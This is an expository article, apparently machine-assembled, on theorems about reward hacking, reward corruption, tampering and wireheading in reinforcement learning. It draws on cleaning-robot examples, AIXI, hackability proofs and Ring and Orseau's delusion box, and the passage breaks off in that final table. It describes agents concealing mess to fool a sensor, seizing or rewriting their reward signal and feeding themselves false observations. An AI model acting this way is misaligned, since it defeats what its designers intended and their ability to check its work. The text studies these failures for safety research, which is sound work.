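# Theorems on what reinforcement-learning agents pursue, how reward signals are corrupted, and which incentives make agents trustworthy

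## What do the theorems assume about agents, rewards and goals?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from a numerical reward. The agent acts, the world responds, and the agent receives a reward. Over many rounds, it shifts towards whatever brings in more reward. Engineers have trained game players, robots and language models this way. The reward stands in for what the designers want, but an agent can earn a high reward without doing what they want. For about two decades, researchers have asked whether a very capable agent would then carry on with the task, seize the reward signal, guard itself against shutdown, or rewrite its own code. Some of their answers are theorems, which hold only for the agents and worlds that fit their definitions.

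### A robot, a sensor and a rug

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates many of its points with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot's reward depends on not seeing any mess, it might close its eyes or cover the mess with something opaque. A simplified version has one room with three possible states: dirty, clean and covered, meaning that a rug hides the dirt. In the dirty room, the robot can wait, vacuum (which works half the time) or pull the rug over the dirt (which always works). A clean or covered room stays as it is. At every step, a sensor gives a reward of 1 if it detects no visible dirt and 0 otherwise. The owner wants the floor to be clean, so the true reward is 1 in the clean room and 0 in the other two states. The observed and true rewards differ only in the covered room.

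This description is a Markov decision process, or MDP: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule that gives the next action. "Vacuum until the floor is clean" is one policy and "use the rug at once" is another. To compare them, the theory adds up the rewards over time into a return,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

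where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step from now on is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

The robot starts in the dirty room, where the reward is 0. The rug gives a reward of 1 at every step from the next one onwards, for a return of $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Vacuuming cleans the floor by the next step half the time and otherwise leaves the robot where it started, so its return $V$ satisfies $V = 0.9 \times (\tfrac12 \times 10 + \tfrac12 \times V)$, which gives $V \approx 8.18$. The rug's return is higher by $\gamma/(2-\gamma)$ at every discount factor $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1, because the rug is quicker and the sensor gives the same reading for both results. In true reward, the rug earns 0 and vacuuming earns 8.18. The rug policy's regret, the true reward it gives up compared with the best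 policy for that environment, is therefore 8.18.

Osei (2026) tested something close to this in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. The grid has 25 cells, four of them dirty, and a disposal bin. The sensor counts the cells that do not read as dirty, and the robot can either carry dirt to the bin or cover it. Osei trained a small neural network on the sensor's count, with an extra term that guided it towards dirt. The trained network scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor and delivered nothing to the bin. A hand-written honest policy, run on 20 random layouts, averaged 23.9 on the sensor and 3.6 deliveries, so the sensor barely distinguishes honest work from concealment. Osei built the loophole deliberately and trained on a single layout, so the result does not show how common such loopholes are.

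*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) lists the assumptions behind an MDP: time comes in steps, the agent freely chooses an action at each step, the next state depends only on the present state and action, and the transition probabilities never change. The paper regards these as roughly in line with common sense. The state may be the position of dirt and obstacles in the house for a robot vacuum cleaner, or the state of the entire universe for an agent at large in the world. The paper does question the assumption that a designer can assign rewards to states so that collecting the most reward amounts to doing the task. Amodei and colleagues point out that rewards also have to be physically implemented. Even the score in a board game has to come from a sensor or a set of transistors, and an agent with enough influence over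 its environment could tamper with them.

### Histories and the universal agent

In an MDP the agent sees the state, but many of the theorems use a more general formalism in which it may not. In each cycle $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$ and receives an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. The record of these so far is the history. A policy maps each history to the next action, or to probabilities over actions. An environment maps each history and action to probabilities over the next observation and reward. Under this formalism the cleaning robot may not know whether the floor is clean or covered, because the reading is the same in both cases and the robot has only its record of having used the rug to tell them apart.

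Reward is only one way to score a history. In their 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau describe an agent partly by a utility function, which gives every history a value between 0 and 1, and a horizon function, which sets how much each future step counts. A reinforcement learner is the special case in which a history's utility is its latest reward.

The best-known agent of this type is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised as a definition of an ideally intelligent agent. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its action rule in one line, which in condensed notation is:

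$$a_k=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{e_k}\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big[\sum_{i=k}^{m}r_i\Big]\sum_{q\in Q}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $e_i$ stands for the observation and reward of cycle $i$ together. The rule is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that stands for a possible world and outputs observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. $U$ is a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. The last sum runs over $Q$, the set of programs whose output on $U$ matches a given sequence of observations and rewards, including everything the agent has already received. Each program has a weight that depends on its length $\ell(q)$ in bits. The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life at step $m$. This version has no discounting because the fixed lifetime already keeps the total finite. The alternating maxima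 and sums do the planning, in the order events would happen. At each future step, the maximum picks the best action, and the sum then averages over the observations and rewards that might come back. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the first action of the best plan.

The weights are AIXI's prior, its degree of belief in each world before it has seen anything. A program of length $L$ gets weight $2^{-L}$, the chance of writing it by tossing a fair coin $L$ times. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million, so simple worlds start with much more weight, but every computable world starts with some. AIXI learns by eliminating programs that make false predictions. Suppose that in one program the reward follows the actual dirt, and that in another, three bits longer, it follows the visible dirt. The shorter program starts with eight times the weight, and as long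 as the robot only vacuums, both fit what it sees. The first time the robot uses the rug and receives a 1, the shorter program has made a false prediction and is permanently removed from the sum.

No computer can run this rule exactly. AIXI is only what Hutter calls limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce approximations that eventually settle on the right answer, but there is no general way to know when they have settled. A universal agent also doesn't have to plan with an explicit model of the world. Kim and Lee's *A Model-Free Universal AI* (February 2026) describes an agent that predicts its own returns directly, and proves that it comes arbitrarily close to optimal in the long run if its hypotheses include the true one about those returns.

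### What "motivation" means

In this literature, a claim about an agent's motive is a claim about optimal policies. *Agent Incentives* (2021) defines an instrumental control incentive, a motive to influence some variable as a means to utility, by a condition that must hold for all optimal policies. In Everitt and colleagues' causal definition (2021), an agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. The cleaning robot has such a motive to cover the dirt because it can use the rug, and doing so raises its return from 8.18 to 9. Every policy that is optimal for the sensor's reward therefore uses the rug.

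The definition of a motive implies nothing about an agent's feelings or internal workings. A lookup table with the entry "if dirty, use rug" would have the same motive as a planner that reasons its way to using the rug. The definition makes it possible to prove claims about motives, but it ties motives to optimality, so it gives no information about an agent that is far from optimal.

### Optimal, learning and trained agents

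An optimal agent knows its environment and follows the policy with the highest expected return. A learning agent starts from a prior and has to learn which environment it is in. AIXI is a learning agent whose policy is optimal relative to its prior but may not be optimal in its actual environment. A trained agent is a real program, usually a neural network, that an algorithm has adjusted in response to rewards.

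A theorem about an optimal agent may not hold for agents that are still learning. Ring and Orseau define an optimal, all-knowing variant of each agent they study and expect the learning version to converge to it, but this fails in general. A 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore and Hutter, cited by Kim and Lee, shows that for any tolerance below a quarter of the reward scale, no deterministic policy, including AIXI, eventually stays within that tolerance of the best achievable value in every environment. The problem is exploration, because an agent that has rejected an action may never try it again and so never learn that it was wrong.

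Trained agents are even further from the agents the theorems assume. Osei's network missed a perfect sensor score that a simple hand-written trick reaches every time. Alex Turner makes a deeper objection in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that reward shapes a network during training, but the finished network need not value reward at all. Rewarding a robot for picking up trash may build routines that recognise and seek out trash, without making the reward signal a goal.

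Everitt and Hutter (2018) defend the idealisation in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, arguing that any intelligent agent has an incentive to reason more like the Bayesian ideal, so agents may approach it as they improve. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions about practical systems from Bayesian results. Their argument doesn't seem to me to answer Turner's objection, because better reasoning makes an agent better at pursuing whatever it pursues, which may or may not be reward. Whether today's models fit the theory is an empirical question.

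### Four ways for a reward to fail

Four terms recur in the literature, and writers do not use them uniformly. The table gives the senses adopted here.

| Term | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The agent scores well on the given reward and badly by the intended one, by whatever route | It pulls the rug over the dirt |
| Reward corruption | The observed reward differs from the true reward in some state, whatever the cause | It stands in the shower, where water short-circuits the sensor and the reward reads 1 |
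| Reward tampering | The agent interferes with the process that produces the reward | It avoids the owner, who was about to recalibrate the sensor |
| Wireheading | The agent takes over its own reward signal and sets it high | It writes a 1 into the memory cell that holds its reward |

The shower example comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). The paper adds to an ordinary MDP a corruption function $C$ that turns the true reward $\dot R(s)$ in state $s$ into the observed reward $\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$. In the example's covered room, $C$ turns 0 into 1. The resulting model, a corrupt reward MDP, can represent sensor faults, wireheading and badly chosen rewards, such as that of a boat-racing agent which circled a lagoon hitting the same targets while it lost every race. The reward signal can therefore be corrupt even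 if the agent did nothing to corrupt it.

Wireheading is one form of tampering. The name goes back to experiments in the 1950s in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed a button to stimulate it and forgot to eat. Tampering also occurs in trained systems, though rarely. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which language models trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks went on to rewrite their own reward function in under 1% of cases.

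The border between hacking and tampering is harder to draw. Everitt and colleagues (2021) do not count gaming a reward function as tampering, but they do count putting a picture in front of the camera that supplies its input. Gaming the function by covering dirt with a rug is not so different from covering the lens with a picture. Whether an act counts as tampering depends on which parts of the world the designers regard as the reward process and what they assumed the agent would leave alone, and a plain MDP does not contain that information.

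Other papers draw these distinctions differently. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) uses wireheading and reward tampering as synonyms for direct manipulation of the reward channel. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into cases where the reward is flawed and cases where the environment has loopholes, but acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. The distinctions matter mainly because the remedies differ. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) observes that ordinary reward hacking calls for a better-specified reward, while wireheading requires a design in which the agent does not control its reward signal.

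### Theorems and statements

A critic of a theorem must either find an error in the proof or reject an assumption. Africa and Ting assume that in every state the agent has an action that sets its observed reward to the maximum, and that the expected reward from honest work always stays below a ceiling that is itself less than the maximum. They prove that the optimal policy then manipulates the reward signal in every state. The proof is short and hard to dispute, but it leaves open whether a given system offers such an action.

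Assuming easy conditions strengthens a result about failure but weakens a guarantee of safety. In the 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues assume an environment with no traps and the option of staying put in any state, because failure under easy conditions is a stronger warning. A safety guarantee applies only if designers can meet each of its assumptions in practice.

Much of the early work is less rigorous. Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", adding proofs where they can. In one argument, they show that two optimal agents coincide in a special case, then say it is "reasonable to assume" that the learning versions behave alike. One of their statements is that a reinforcement learner will use a delusion box, a device that lets it rewrite its own observations. Everitt and Hutter also put semi-formal statements in their main text and back many of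 them with formal results in an appendix.

A statement of this sort may well be true, but it often omits some of the conditions it depends on, and those conditions can be surprising. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues re-examined earlier proposals for preventing tampering and found assumptions that "would be easy to miss without careful causal modeling". One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties can read the reward function, the agent may still have a reason to change it, to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

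## Which goals can a reward express, and when is a substitute reward safe?

Training an agent by reward presupposes that some reward function describes the goal. The computer scientist Richard Sutton made this assumption explicit in the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a number the agent receives. Even where a correct reward exists, designers often write a proxy instead, a substitute that is easier to state or measure, such as "no visible dirt" for "a clean floor". Whether a goal has a correct reward is a separate problem from whether a given proxy is safe to optimise, and there are theorems about both.

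### Which preferences reduce to a reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to find exactly what the hypothesis requires. They represent a goal as a ranking of histories and of lotteries over histories, such as an even chance of one history or another. The reward they look for is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the agent's latest observation and action. Their first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classical theory of rational choice:

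- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A ranking meets these conditions exactly when some utility function over histories has expected values in the same order. But that utility may depend on the whole history, which a Markov reward cannot do. The paper therefore adds a fifth condition. Put the same first step $t$ in front of two possible continuations. The preference between them may weaken by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, but it may not reverse. All five conditions hold exactly when the utility breaks down step by step,

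$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t\cdot h$ is the step $t$ followed by the history $h$. The discount can differ from step to step, so the formula covers tasks that end as well as tasks that continue forever. On this reading, the reward hypothesis is true of goals that meet the five conditions and false of all others.

Some ordinary goals can't be expressed by a single reward. Suppose an owner wants the robot to clean as many rooms as possible while keeping average noise within a limit. Plan A cleans one room and is exactly at the limit. Plan B cleans three rooms but is one unit over. Plan C cleans nothing and is one unit under. The owner prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. But a coin toss between B and C averages 1.5 rooms and is exactly at the limit, while a coin toss between A and C averages only 0.5 rooms, so the owner prefers the toss that includes B. This reversal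 violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example, along with one that violates continuity. The owner could return to a single reward by subtracting a fixed penalty for each unit of noise, but would then have to accept any amount of noise in exchange for enough clean rooms.

### A task that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked what a reward can express when the environment and its states are fixed. One of their definitions of a task is a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy is optimal and every other policy is worse. If only one policy is acceptable, the designer can usually express the task by giving a reward of 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for any other. For some larger sets, no reward expresses the task.

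Their main counterexample has two states and two actions. In household terms, a robot alternates between the kitchen and the bathroom, and in each room it wipes with a red or a blue cloth. For hygiene, the owner wants a different cloth in each room and doesn't care which goes where. Let $K(x)$ be the total discounted reward the robot collects in the kitchen with cloth $x$, and $B(y)$ the total in the bathroom with cloth $y$. Each policy's return is one kitchen term plus one bathroom term, and

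$$[K(\text{red})+B(\text{blue})]+[K(\text{blue})+B(\text{red})]=[K(\text{red})+B(\text{red})]+[K(\text{blue})+B(\text{blue})].$$

The two acceptable policies are on the left and the two unacceptable ones are on the right. If both acceptable policies earned more than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger, which is impossible. Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount factor or how actions move the agent between states does not help.

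The right cloth for the bathroom depends on which cloth the robot used in the kitchen, and the state does not record that. In terms of the fifth condition, the first step reverses the owner's preference between continuations, since the owner prefers blue after red and red after blue. If the state also records the last cloth used, a reward of 1 for changing cloths expresses the task. The tasks a Markov reward can express therefore depend on what the designer includes in the state.

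Such failures also occur in randomly sampled tasks. Abel and colleagues sampled tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some tasks had no suitable reward. The share of tasks with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. For a known environment, a linear program either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The designer needs to know the environment because some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

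### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

A correct reward may still be hard to learn from because the agent receives it too rarely. Designers are then tempted to add bonuses for progress. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best, and neither does adding a constant to every reward if the agent runs forever. A bonus for a particular event is riskier. For example, Amodei and colleagues warn that a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes may make more messes so that it can clean them up.

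In the one-room example without the rug and with $\gamma=0.9$, suppose the robot can also empty its dust bag onto a clean floor, and gets a bonus of 3 each time the room goes from dirty to clean. A robot that cleans up and then leaves the floor alone gets a return of 10.91. One that cleans, dirties the floor and cleans again, forever, gets 13.45. The cycle gives the higher return whenever the bonus is above 2.

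In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of bonus that avoids this, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole run, the bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0),$$

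because each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, and only the starting state's potential is left over. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays exactly as it was. The argument needs bounded potentials and the same discount factor in the bonus as in the return.

If the clean room in the example has a potential of 3 and the dirty room has a potential of 0, the robot receives 2.7 for getting the room clean, loses 0.3 at every step the room stays clean, and loses 3 for dirtying it again.

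| Policy | Return without a bonus | With a bonus of 3 for cleaning | With the potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, then leave the floor alone | 8.18 | 10.91 | 8.18 |
| Clean, dirty the floor and repeat | 3.10 | 13.45 | 3.10 |

Shaping preserves the reward's flaws as well. If the sensor's reward favours pulling the rug over the dirt, it still does so after shaping.

### When two rewards disagree about an improvement

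For proxies that do change the ranking, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of what can go wrong. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for a policy's expected return under two rewards. The rewards are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

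Two rewards are hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers the return under the other. In the cleaning room, the sensor's reward and the true reward are hackable, since switching from the vacuum to the rug raises the sensor's return and lowers the true return. The definition covers every pair of policies because training may stop well short of the optimum.

A pair of rewards is unhackable for uninteresting reasons if the two are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies identically, or if one is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return. A designer would like a simpler reward between these extremes, one that ignores some of the original reward's distinctions between policies but never reverses any.

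Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each room has a true value of 1, a proxy that gives 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Ignoring differences in value can also make a proxy hackable. Giving 1 for every room is unhackable if the true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although their true value is only 2.5.

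Even the safe proxies in this example are safe only if the robot doesn't act at random. With the proxy that leaves out the kitchen, a robot that cleans only the attic, at random one day in ten, averages 0.1 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, every day, averages 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The first robot scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward, so the pair is hackable.

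### Why randomised policies rule out safe proxies

This holds in every finite MDP, because expected return is linear in the discounted count of visits to each state. The policy of vacuuming until the floor is clean spends 1.82 discounted steps in the dirty room and 8.18 in the clean one, while the rug policy spends 1 in the dirty room and 9 in the covered one. A policy's expected return is the sum of each state's count times its reward. If rewards also depend on actions, the same calculation works with a separate count for each state and action. In vector notation, $J_R(\pi)=R\cdot F^\pi$, where $F^\pi$ lists the policy's discounted visit counts.

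If a set of policies contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to it, then any unhackable pair of non-trivial rewards on that set must be equivalent. Skalse and colleagues prove that small changes in action probabilities around such a policy produce every small change in visit counts that the environment allows. A change $x$ in the counts changes the two returns by $R_1\cdot x$ and $R_2\cdot x$. We can keep only the parts of the reward vectors that lie along possible changes, scale both to length 1, and choose $x$ in the direction of the first minus the second. If the angle between them is $\theta$, the first return changes in proportion to $1-\cos\theta$ and the second in proportion to $-(1-\cos\theta)$. Unless the angle is zero, one return rises while the other falls, so the pair is hackable. If the angle is zero, the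 rewards are positive multiples of each other along every possible change, so they rank all policies identically.

The result still applies if the set contains only sensible policies, such as those with close to the best return on the proxy or those that nearly always take the same action in each state. For example, two robots both vacuum 90% of the time while the room is dirty. In the remaining 10%, one uses the rug and the other waits. The robot that uses the rug gets a return of 8.32 from the sensor but 6.81 in true reward, while the robot that waits gets 8.02 in both.

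Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. One misranked pair of policies makes two rewards hackable, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to reach either policy. For example, a dishwashing reward would undervalue solving climate change, but they note that this matters little because a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to do so. Hackability means that a bad outcome is possible, but doesn't measure how likely it is. In earlier experiments they cite, optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

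### Finite sets of policies and flawed world models

Safe and useful proxies do exist on a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic policies of a finite MDP. Skalse and colleagues proved this in 2022, but left out the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* added it in May 2026. Under this condition, for any reward $R_1$, there is a non-trivial reward $R_2$ that is neither hackable with it nor equivalent to it.

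The proof gradually changes $R_1$ into its negative. Some pair of policies must reverse its order during this change, and just before the first reversal that pair is tied. Stopping at the tie gives a reward that ranks the pair equally, though $R_1$ does not, and reverses the order of no other pair. If the visit counts all lie on one line, however, every pair becomes tied at the same moment and the resulting reward is trivial. The simplest such case is a set of two policies. A second reward can rank them the same way, the opposite way or equally, so it must be equivalent, hackable or trivial.

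The theorem guarantees that some safe proxy exists, but the one a designer has chosen may still be unsafe. There may also be few safe proxies. Skalse and colleagues analyzed an environment with two states and four deterministic policies. Reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 strict rankings of these policies, and in each of the 12, only one pair of policies can be tied without tying all four.

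An agent with a perfect reward can also go wrong if it plans with a flawed world model, its internal estimate of how actions change the world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines two transition models as exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Return is not linear in the transition probabilities, so the paper uses slopes instead of the proof that works for rewards. In a finite MDP, a policy's return is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so it changes smoothly with them. If some small change to a policy raises the return under one model and lowers it under the other, the models rank the original and changed policies in opposite orders. If no such change exists anywhere in an open set, the two models rank all policies identically. Two models that are neither trivial nor equivalent are therefore exploitable on any set of policies that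 contains an open set. The result does not hold for every finite set. The paper constructs a case with three policies that every possible transition model ranks in the same order, so all the models are equivalent on that set.

The paper does offer a guarantee for readers who can tolerate small errors. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that for every state and action the two models' probabilities for any set of next states differ by at most $\delta$. The models can then never disagree by more than $\varepsilon$ in both directions about a pair of policies, provided that

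$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\le\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

The left side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the limit is 11 steps. At a horizon of 100 steps, where returns can reach 100, the same model error allows disagreements of almost 50. The paper shows that the bound is tight, so some pairs of models do disagree that much.

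### Proxies that work under ordinary behaviour

Requiring a proxy to rank every pair of policies correctly is too strict. Another definition of a reasonable proxy, from research on robust decision-making, assumes that its error never exceeds a constant $c$ at any step. Returns are then off by at most $c/(1-\gamma)$, and the best policy for the proxy falls short of the true optimum by at most twice that. In the cleaning room the sensor can be wrong by 1, so the guarantee allows a loss of 20 when the highest possible return is 10. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that in many realistic cases the error in some states is arbitrarily large.

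A designer usually has some ordinary pattern of behaviour in mind and picks a proxy that tracks the goal under that pattern. Average speed, for example, is a fair measure of traffic flow as long as people drive normally. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore fix a base policy to represent the ordinary behaviour, and require the proxy and the true reward to have a correlation $r>0$ over the states and actions that policy visits. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy does.

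The definition fits the five cases they tested: simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, a language model trained on human preferences, and a small grid world. In each case, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but unrestricted training on the proxy pushed the true reward below the base policy's level. In the traffic simulation, the trained cars blocked a motorway on-ramp, which raised average speed but left the cars behind them waiting indefinitely.

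Their main theorem limits the damage. Let $J$ now be the average reward per step (the return multiplied by $1-\gamma$), and let $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ be the standard deviations of the true reward $R$ and the proxy $\tilde R$ under the base policy $\pi_b$. Then

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_b,R)}{\sigma_R}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_b,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

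$\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's visits depart from the base policy's, and it grows very large when the new policy spends its time in places the base policy rarely goes. The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy. Under a new policy, the remainder can inflate the proxy by at most the square-root term, so any gain in the proxy beyond that term must come from the true reward.

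In the cleaning room, suppose that while the room is dirty, the base policy vacuums 50% of the time, waits 49% and uses the rug 1%. The sensor and the true reward then have a correlation of 0.94.

| Policy | Sensor's reward per step | True reward per step | $\chi^2$ | Lower bound on change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0 | – | – |
| Always vacuum | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.10 | +0.07 | +0.14 |
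| Use the rug at once | 0.90 | 0.00 | 29 | −0.71 | −0.67 |

The theorem guarantees that constant vacuuming is an improvement but gives no such guarantee for the rug, even though the rug scores higher on the sensor. This is the theoretical case for penalising departures from a reference policy during training. The theorem applies only if the new policy never goes anywhere the base policy doesn't, and if someone knows the correlation, which requires at least some measurements of the true reward. Even then, there may be no policy with a positive lower bound. Hacking is also defined relative to the base policy, so if the base policy is poor, a policy that barely beats it still doesn't count as hacking.

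### Does true reward turn only once?

In many experiments, true reward rises and then falls as the proxy is optimised more strongly. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) tried to prove that this is the general shape. Their simplest case is best-of-$n$ sampling, where a language model writes $n$ answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest proxy score. A larger $n$ means stronger optimisation. They rescale the scores so that those of ordinary answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and state that expected true reward then either moves in one direction as $n$ grows or has a single turning point. This allows true reward to keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

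The theorem as printed covers any bounded, non-negative true reward, and that is too broad. The chance that the best of $n$ scores lies between $a$ and $b$ is $b^n-a^n$. Suppose an answer is good, with true reward 1, if its proxy score lies between 0.4 and 0.8 or between 0.995 and 0.999, and has true reward 0 otherwise. Expected true reward then turns three times:

| Number of answers $n$ | 1 | 2 | 20 | 400 | 1,000 |
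|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true reward | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The claim does hold for best-of-$n$ under a further assumption, that true reward itself turns at most once as the proxy score rises. Let $g(u)$ be the average true reward of answers with score $u$, and suppose that it is smooth, rises up to a score $u^*$ and falls after that. Integrating by parts and treating $n$ as continuous, the slope of expected true reward is

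$$\int_0^1 g'(u)\,u^n\ln(1/u)\,du.$$

Dividing the slope by $(u^*)^n$ does not change its sign. After this division, the positive contributions from scores below $u^*$ shrink as $n$ grows, and the negative contributions from scores above $u^*$ grow in magnitude, so once the slope is negative, it stays negative. If $g$ falls first and then rises, the same argument works with the signs reversed.

The added assumption is plausible when a reward model simply becomes less reliable at high scores. It fails if some high-scoring answers are excellent and others exploit a flaw. This matters because Khalaf and colleagues use the single turning point to justify a search for the best $n$. In the example above, a search that stopped at 20 answers would settle on a small $n$ and miss the higher peak near 400.

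### Repairing a proxy with human comparisons

A designer can also correct the proxy instead of limiting optimisation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) represents the true reward as the proxy plus an unknown correction for each transition. The method trains a policy on the current reward, asks people to compare its runs with those of a reference policy, adjusts the correction to fit their answers, and repeats.

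Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove two sorts of guarantee, under different assumptions. One limits cumulative regret, the total shortfall over $T$ rounds, to growth in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. It assumes that the true return is linear in known features of a run, and that people's choices follow a standard statistical model in which they answer more reliably when the difference in return is larger. It also requires a version of the method that deliberately explores the most uncertain policies. They could not run that version in complex environments, so the guarantee does not cover their experiments.

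The other guarantee covers the version they ran. If the trained policy is the same in two successive rounds, it earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. This is because the repaired reward agrees with every comparison so far, including all those between this policy's runs and the reference policy's. The policy is optimal for the repaired reward, so that reward never ranks one of its runs below a reference run, and therefore the people never did either. The guarantee requires people to answer without error, judge each run by how far its actions fell short of optimal ones, and compare every possible pair of runs from the two policies. Training must also find an optimal policy each time. The paper calls the assumption about how people judge runs strong for its experiments. The theorem also doesn't show that the policy ever stops changing. If it does, the repaired and true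 rewards are unhackable, but only relative to the set of two policies, the trained one and the reference.

The method beat the reference policy in all four simulated environments and matched or outperformed the alternatives. These tests generated comparisons from the true reward instead of collecting them from people. Longer training on the final repaired reward kept or improved performance in the traffic and pandemic simulations, but it eventually made patients' results worse in the insulin simulation.

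## What does an agent do when it can write its own reward?

A capable agent may be able to take control of the physical channel that delivers its reward, even if the reward measures exactly the right thing. In 2011, Ring and Orseau gave four ideal agents a device for doing this, called the delusion box, and worked out which of them would use it.

### The delusion box and four agents

The delusion box sits between the agent and the rest of the world and transforms each observation before the agent receives it. The agent writes the box's program as part of each action. At the start, the program passes everything through unchanged. The box stands for any shortcut that lets the agent alter its own observations, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers the reward.

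The four agents all plan in the same way and differ in what gives them utility.

| Agent | Source of utility | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | The reward in its latest observation | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, judged only from its observations; each step of delay halves the utility | Shows itself the shortest sequence of observations that meets the goal |
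| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Shows itself a sequence it can easily predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Having ruled out as many possible worlds as it can by a set time in the future | Does not use it consistently |

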